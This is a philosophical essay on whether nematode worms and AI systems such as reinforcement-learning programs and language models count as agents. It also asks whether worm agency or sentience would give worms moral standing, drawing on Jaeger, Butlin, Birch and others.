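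It is even hard to say which individual would be the agent. Thousands of people can use copies of one model at once, and each copy has its own notes and task. A company can also replace the model while keeping the notes. We could count one agent, thousands, or a new one after each replacement. Perrier (2025) argues that such problems with identity, continuity, persistence and consistency cast doubt on whether AI systems are agents, and recommends that developers measure these properties before, during and after deployment. Worms don't raise this problem, because we can identify each one by its body.

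Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) makes self-production central to its case against artificial agency. Jaeger argues that an agent must set its own goals. A living thing's first goal is to go on existing, which nobody gave it, because it continually makes itself. To succeed, it must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people, so in Jaeger's view it either acts on their behalf or doesn't act at all.

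Jaeger thinks this is true of language models even though nobody programs their answers directly, because people gave them the task of completing text. He also thinks that making the models larger wouldn't make them agents, since agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

Jaeger concedes that a program can imitate self-production, as John von Neumann's self-reproducing patterns on a grid do. But he doubts that such a program would be alive, because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. Those enzymes work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. So nobody could move a cell's "software" to a different machine without moving the rest of the cell too.

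This is a real difference between cells and computers, but it isn't obvious that it matters for agency. Jaeger also has to claim that a goal belongs to a system only if it comes from the system's making itself. His treatment of self-sacrifice makes that claim doubtful. He admits that some organisms give up their lives, and explains most such cases by the benefit to their offspring, relatives or others of their species. If so, natural selection gave them a goal that doesn't come from keeping themselves going. If a goal that comes from selection can belong to an animal, it is hard to see why one that comes from training can never belong to a machine.

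A second part of Li's thesis makes Jaeger's contrast between worms and machines even harder to maintain. Li built small artificial networks that use only random noise and each unit's local predictions, with no explicit reward to maximise. The networks still sought out rewarding signals, and when given a choice of tasks, they formed preferences that depended on their starting state and the pattern of noise. Jaeger could reply that Li wrote the rule by which the networks change, but worms didn't write the rules by which they learn either. The remaining contrast is that a worm must act to keep existing and the networks needn't.

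A guide dog serves purposes that its breeders and trainers chose, but it still acts when it leads its owner across the road. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly replies that machines can act even if their agency depends on human agency. Jaeger would say that the dog, unlike the machine, was already an agent before anyone trained it. He would be right that the reply assumes that machines can act, which he denies, so it needs an account of acting that doesn't depend on self-production.

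Suppose a language model in a loop earned money by writing software and spent it on renting the computer it ran on. If it earned too little, it would stop running, so its dealings with customers could go well or badly for the system itself, much as feeding can for a worm. Jaeger could still deny that it is an agent, because it wouldn't make its own chips. Barandiaran and colleagues would find that harder, since they allow that a self-sustaining system could consist of habits, not only molecules.

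Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't handle ambiguous or badly defined problems, and that general intelligence is therefore extremely unlikely without natural agency. This claim about abilities has held up less well. According to Ferreira, AI systems can now revise their plans, check their progress and continue until a long task is complete. None of them makes its own parts, so they could still fail to be agents in Jaeger's sense. But then we could infer less about what a system can do from whether it is an agent in his sense.

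### Learning what actions lead to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers an account of action that applies to machines even if they aren't alive. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action must come from learning. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck when it sees one. The sight of red then causes pecking because red was associated with pellets in the bird's past.

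Butlin thinks Dretske's criterion is too permissive. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct labels and adjusting its connections. As a result, an internal pattern that correlates with pandas came to cause the answer "panda", which meets the criterion. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its answers don't affect which pictures it sees next, so it has no reason to choose an answer for the sake of what follows.

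A reinforcement-learning program does have to deal with what follows. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, it shifts its estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

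Suppose opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where picking up a treasure scores 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway toward its target. The first time the program picks up the treasure, the error is 10, so the estimate for picking it up rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is

$$0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5,$$

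and the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The program is now more likely to open the door, although doing so has never scored a point.

Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and proposes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they lead to. He draws several consequences:

| System | Is it an agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program during training | Increasingly | Learning explains more and more of what it does |
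| The same program after its training has stopped | Yes | Its outputs still come from the right kind of learning |
| Program that plans with a model its programmer supplied | No | It hasn't learned |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Program trained to copy a game-playing agent's moves | No | Its own training ignored what the moves led to |

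The last case is the most contentious, because the copy might make exactly the same moves as the original. Butlin accepts this because he thinks agency depends partly on a system's history. Anyone who thinks only present abilities matter will reject his view. But it explains why looking like an agent isn't enough to be one, as with a simulated fly that walks well.

The digital sphinx is still an awkward case for Butlin. Its makers used reinforcement learning to train the network that drives the legs, and each movement affected the next sensor readings. It seems to be an agent by his definition, even though its only goal is to move its legs as a fly does. He could accept this because he is defining minimal agency, which doesn't require an impressive goal.

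Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that programs which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

Language models that have had only their original training fail Butlin's test, because during that training their predictions don't affect the text they see next. Further training can change this. In 2022 Butlin mentioned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by reinforcement learning to give answers people liked. How the test applies to such a system depends on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole answer, and each round of training ends after one answer, the model is in much the same position as the program with the slot machines. If an output is a single word, each one changes the text the model uses to produce the next, and the model can learn to choose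 words for their effect on later ones.

The uncertainty largely disappears when developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. A model that gets a reward only when a program works can learn to run a test first, because the result helps it later. This is much like learning to open the door. Sripada also treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*.

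It is less clear that the worm passes. Worms learn to avoid harmful bacteria, but this learning doesn't seem to depend on the results of their movements. The best evidence that they pass comes from the T-shaped maze experiment. If the worms learned to turn toward one arm because the turn led to food, they are agents by Butlin's definition, but if they only learned to follow cues that had accompanied food, the experiment doesn't show that they are. Butlin sets aside accounts of agency designed for living things and says his own account needs testing outside machine learning, so the worm may be a reason to revise it.

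### Describing oneself without maintaining oneself

The two kinds of system also differ in how they refer to themselves:

| Kind of self-reference | Worm | Language model in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-production | Makes and repairs its own cells | None |
| Self-world discrimination | Motor signals that sustain or dampen its responses to what it senses | A record of its own commands, which it can compare with their results |
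| Self-model | No good evidence | Possible, if information about its own abilities affects what it does |
| Self-directed thought | No sign of any | Sentences about itself, which may or may not express thoughts |

The record of commands works rather like a corollary discharge, because a copy of what the model has done returns to it as input, though the record is far more detailed than the worm's signals. If a file has changed since the model last read it, the model can check the record for a command that would have made the change. If there is one, the model can attribute the change to itself, and if not, to somebody else. But the surrounding program keeps and labels the record. If an engineer inserted a false entry, the model might treat another person's change as its own, just as a displaced ant runs to where its nest would have been if the ant had not been moved.

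A self-model requires more than a record. A language model that passes a long multiplication to a calculator might be using information about its own weakness at arithmetic, or it might only have learned to use calculators for long multiplications, much as a worm's touch neurons trigger backing up. To tell these apart, a developer could improve the model's arithmetic, let it see its new results, and check whether it stops using the calculator for multiplications it can now do.

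A language model's statements about itself are the hardest to interpret, because it learns from text in which people constantly write "I" and can produce such sentences whether or not they describe anything inside it. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents rather than as models. If a language model is only a model of how people write, then the "I" in its sentence "I feel uncertain" needn't refer to the language model.

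An experimenter could test whether a statement depends on the state it describes. In a language model, a pattern of internal activity often goes with a particular topic, such as the sea. The experimenter could add that pattern while the model processed text about something else, then ask the model whether it detected anything unusual and, if so, what. The model would have to answer before it wrote anything about the sea, because otherwise it could infer the topic from its own words, as any reader could.

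The experimenter would also need runs in which nothing had been added. If the model claimed to detect something in 30 of 100 altered runs and in 28 of 100 unaltered ones, its claims would be almost no evidence that it had detected anything. If it named the right topic in 30 altered runs and never claimed to detect anything in the unaltered ones, its claims would depend on its internal state at least some of the time. Even then, the experiment would show only that the model can report a state, not that it uses that information to decide what to do.

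Biologists have tested the worm's signals about its own movement in a similar way. For example, when they killed the RIM neurons, the signal in AIY disappeared. That signal carries very little information, but it depends on what the worm is doing and helps the worm keep going. A language model can write pages about itself, and each claim needs its own test of whether it is connected in this way to the system that produced it.

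## Would agency give a worm moral standing?

A worm can't tell us whether it is in pain, so we have to judge its moral standing from what it does and how its body works. Agency could be relevant for two reasons. The behaviour that makes a worm look like an agent may also be evidence that it is sentient, and few people deny that an animal's suffering matters. Or agency may give a being moral standing by itself, even if the being feels nothing.

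Not every kind of agency is evidence of feeling. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when it swims toward food, but hardly anyone concludes that it feels pleasure. People who think worms may be sentient point to more specific abilities, such as learning and weighing danger against reward.

### Six markers of consciousness

Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023), in *The Conscious Nematode*, ask whether *C. elegans* has minimal consciousness. By this they mean that being the worm feels like something, even if the worm has no thoughts about itself. They took markers of consciousness from several rival theories and gave a verdict on each:

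| Marker | Does the worm have it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states of the whole nervous system | Yes | It sleeps, and some anaesthetics change its behaviour |
| Combining information | Yes | It combines chemical signals, touch and temperature |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Hunger and experience change what attracts it |
| Embodiment and a self | Perhaps | It has corollary discharge and detects its own kind by their pheromones |
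| Representing objects or its own body | Not known | Any such maps seem limited |
| Selective attention | Not known | None |

The two clear verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. About three-quarters of the neurons that are active in a waking worm go quiet when it sleeps, but a laptop's activity also drops when it goes to sleep, so the drop alone is not a reason to think that either state feels like anything. The evidence from anaesthetics is mixed. Isoflurane affects worms in a dose-dependent way, as it does vertebrates, but worms don't respond to propofol, which reliably makes people unconscious.

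The evidence on combining information includes a calculation based on integrated information theory. According to this theory, a system is conscious if its parts generate more information together than separately, and a quantity called $\phi$ measures the difference. Nobody can calculate $\phi$ for all of the worm's neurons, so researchers reduced 277 of them to a simulated network of six units and estimated a related quantity, which was above zero. But on this theory, any system with feedback between its parts has a positive $\phi$, so someone who doesn't already accept the theory learns little from the worm's result.

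Flexible evaluation matters most for moral standing because it comes closest to finding things good or bad. Worms normally approach salt, but after fifteen minutes with salt and no food, they strongly avoid it. The avoidance wears off within five minutes. An adjustable reflex could also explain this change, and nobody has shown that worms can lastingly reverse an arbitrary learned preference.

Becerra and colleagues also answer researchers who deny that worms are conscious. One group of theorists treats *unlimited associative learning* as a marker of consciousness. It includes learning to link a signal with something that happens after the signal has stopped. Worms have failed tests of this. But the theorists who proposed the marker say that although an animal that has it is probably conscious, an animal may be conscious without it.

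Barron and Klein raise a different objection, that worms don't head for remembered places. Becerra and colleagues reply that fruit fly larvae search in much the same way as worms, yet several theories that exclude worms count flies as conscious. A sceptic could accept that a fly becomes conscious only as it matures, but otherwise needs another reason to exclude the worm.

Becerra and colleagues think consciousness may not need any of these abilities. A simple animal might have only a raw sensation, like white noise, that tells it nothing about its body or surroundings. A worm whose only experience was neutral in this way would be conscious but not sentient, because it couldn't suffer.

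### Does weighing hunger against danger involve feeling?

A hungry worm that crosses a ring of sugar to reach the smell of food seems to come closer to suffering, because it puts up with something harmful to get something good. Biologists call this a motivational trade-off. The psychologist Michel Cabanac thought that animals make such trade-offs by comparing how good and bad things feel. In one experiment, thirsty rats drank more when the tunnel to the drink was warmer and when the drink was sweeter. Each small change in warmth or sweetness slightly changed how much they drank. Cabanac proposed that the rats were weighing both on a single scale of pleasure and discomfort.

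Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, applied eight criteria, including trade-offs, to animals such as octopuses and crabs. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, count the worm as meeting five of them. Five may be too many. The learning criterion, as summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals*, requires an animal to learn new ways to avoid harm that go beyond classical conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to signal another. Worms learn to avoid the smell of harmful bacteria, but this may be only classical conditioning.

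Zalucki and colleagues don't believe the worm's score shows that it is sentient. They assumed for the sake of argument that trade-offs require feeling, then looked for the neurons that would have to produce that feeling. Their example was octanol, an odour that repels worms. A feeding worm backs away from it quickly but briefly, then moves forward again. A hungry worm is slower to back away, but it reverses for longer and leaves in a new direction.

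Zalucki and colleagues pieced the circuit together from experiments in which other researchers had killed, silenced or activated particular neurons. Worms without ASH neurons ignore dilute octanol, whether or not they are hungry. Killing the AIB neurons makes hungry worms stop as quickly as fed ones, and making AIB less active has the opposite effect on fed worms. In the resulting circuit, ASH and AWC detect odours, AIB combines their signals, RIM adjusts the response, and AVA drives the reversal. They conclude that these five types of neuron are necessary and sufficient for the trade-off.

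The circuit resembles several in mammals. In a stretch reflex, sensory neurons connect to layers of neurons in the spinal cord, which connect to neurons that move the muscles. Zalucki and colleagues point out that a spinal cord cut off from the brain isn't thought to feel anything. The retina and the first visual area of the cortex have broadly similar layers, but people can see flashes of light when researchers bypass the retina by stimulating the optic nerve, or when they stimulate visual areas beyond the first. Zalucki and colleagues argue that if such circuits are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience in people, a similar one is unlikely to produce experience in a worm.

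Defenders of worm sentience can question the comparison because a retina sends its signals to a large brain for further processing. A worm has no such brain, so a similar circuit could have a different role in it. The circuit is also less self-contained than the list of five suggests. Serotonin from the NSM neurons and octopamine from the RIC neurons affect how a worm responds to octanol, and Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested how silencing or activating RIM or AVA changes that response.

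A more general reply is that finding the circuit behind a behaviour doesn't show that the animal feels nothing. In mice, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus can drive the search for food, but we don't infer that mice never feel hungry. Brembs points out that once biologists know the worm's circuit, its apparent trade-off between hunger and the risk of drying out can be explained by a single inhibitory connection. He warns that as biologists learn more about how brains work, they could explain away any behavioural sign of sentience in this way.

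This reply leaves open the possibility that worms are sentient, but it doesn't make the trade-off good evidence that they are. We have other reasons to think that mice feel hunger, including how similar their brains are to ours. If a few neurons explain everything the worm does here, its behaviour gives us little reason to add a feeling to the explanation.

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that the worm's whole nervous system is too simple for consciousness. Weir, in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, replies that 302 neurons are a simple system only if the processes inside each neuron don't matter much, and researchers don't know whether they do. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about the animal as a whole, but the connections between neurons seem enough to explain this trade-off.

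In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) therefore look at how an animal makes a trade-off. They list seven possible mechanisms, four of which involve feeling. For example, an animal might consciously compare a pain with a reward, or a pain might take up all its attention. But one unconscious state could also suppress another. They give the example of the worm, which becomes less sensitive to harmful chemicals when it is hungry.

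Brown and Birch contrast the worm's trade-off with that of bumblebees choosing between a hot feeder and a cooler one. Most bees put up with the heat when the hot feeder had much sweeter food. They had to decide before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned about the feeders. The worm responds to chemicals already reaching it, and its neurons add up the signals for and against going forward. In the worm's behavior, Brown and Birch find none of the features that would make a trade-off good evidence of sentience. They don't rule out worm sentience, and they note that worms may be capable of some spatial learning, as the maze experiments suggest.

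In his 2024 book, Birch is also sceptical that nematodes are sentient. According to SelfAwarePatterns, he is fairly confident that stimulus and response drive their behaviour, although he treats insects as serious candidates for sentience. So a worm's agency is at best weak evidence that it can suffer, because we can explain most of the features that make its behaviour flexible without assuming that it feels anything.

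### Could agency matter without feeling?

Agency might be a source of moral standing in its own right, not only evidence of something else that is. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that *robust agency* might be enough to give AI systems moral standing even without consciousness, though they acknowledge that this is more controversial than basing moral standing on consciousness.

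Robust agency takes much more than responding flexibly to one's surroundings. At the lowest level of robust agency, an agent sets and pursues goals using beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects his desire for the drug. A rational agent can also judge whether it has good reasons for what it believes and wants, and act on that judgement.

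There is no evidence that worms reflect on anything, so a worm could qualify only at the lowest level. Whether it does depends on what we count as a belief or a desire. If it is enough that we can predict its behavior from the intentional stance, a worm may qualify, but so may a thermostat, and few people think we can wrong a thermostat. A stricter reading requires states that represent how things are and how the agent wants them to be, and that combine to produce its actions. The experiment with food pellets gave evidence of such states in rats, but no worm has passed a similar test, so a worm probably falls short of robust agency.

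Paul Taylor would accept a much less demanding kind of agency. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that every living thing has a good of its own and pursues it in its own way, and that this gives it moral standing whether or not it is conscious. A worm clearly qualifies, since things can go well or badly for it, but so do the bacteria it eats. If all organisms have equal standing, as Taylor held, his view gives us little guidance about a worm in particular, because even washing our hands is likely to kill something with the same standing.

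Peter Singer and many others think that only sentient beings have moral standing. On this view, a being that can't feel anything has no interests for us to harm. Stopping it from reaching its goal doesn't make anything worse for it, because it has no point of view. The way we treat companies provides some support for this. A company may pursue a goal for decades, but if its owners close it down, we worry about the employees and customers, not about the company.

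People who think agency matters can reply that a company is a poor example, because its goals depend on the people who run it. They can also appeal to the philosopher David Chalmers's case of conscious beings that have serious goals but never feel pleasure or suffering. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill one of them for a trivial reason. If he is right, moral standing doesn't require experiences that feel good or bad. But these beings are conscious, so the case doesn't show that agency would be enough without consciousness. People's intuitions differ widely about a being that has plans but no consciousness.

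This disagreement matters more for AI systems than for worms. A future machine might have robust agency without feeling anything, and then we would need to know whether agency is enough for moral standing. A worm with neither feeling nor robust agency would have no standing on either of these views, though it would on Taylor's.

### What should we do about so many worms?

Even a small chance that worms matter could be important because there are so many of them. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ nematodes live in the top 15 centimetres of the world's soils. That is more than 50 billion for every human being. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that nematodes are sentient, and that if they are, each one's welfare matters a millionth as much as a person's. Multiplying the three numbers gives

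$$4.4 \times 10^{20} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 4.4 \times 10^{8},$$

so the nematodes in the soil would together matter as much as 440 million people. If both fractions were one in a billion instead, they would matter as much as 440 people.

Some people take calculations like this as a reason to give nematodes a great deal of attention, while others take them as a reason to distrust the method, since we can't determine by experiment whether a millionth or a billionth is closer to the truth. It is also unclear how to help nematodes. Ploughing a field kills some and changes how many hatch later. Even if we knew they were sentient, we couldn't say whether ploughing made things better or worse for them without knowing whether their lives are mostly pleasant or mostly painful.

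The choice is more manageable in a laboratory, where people decide what happens to each worm. Weir describes the harm that can come from confidently denying that others feel pain. Before the late 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that babies didn't feel meaningful pain. The evidence of pain was always far better for babies than it is for worms.

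Being too generous can also do harm. If strict rules made experiments on worms difficult, some researchers might use mice instead, and there is much better evidence that mice suffer. According to Weir, the animal ethicist Gary Francione worries that people who attribute feelings to plants weaken the case for protecting animals. Treating worms like cats in law could weaken it too. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient, as *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* explains, but it doesn't cover nematodes.

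People who disagree about worm sentience can still agree on easy precautions, such as not using more worms than an experiment needs, and on which experiments would be informative. Becerra and colleagues suggest repeating the learning tests that worms have failed, using stimuli that matter more to them, such as harmful bacteria. If worms could link a signal to harm that began only after the signal had gone, the case for stronger precautions would be better. Another failure would be less informative, because an animal might be able to suffer without being able to learn this way.
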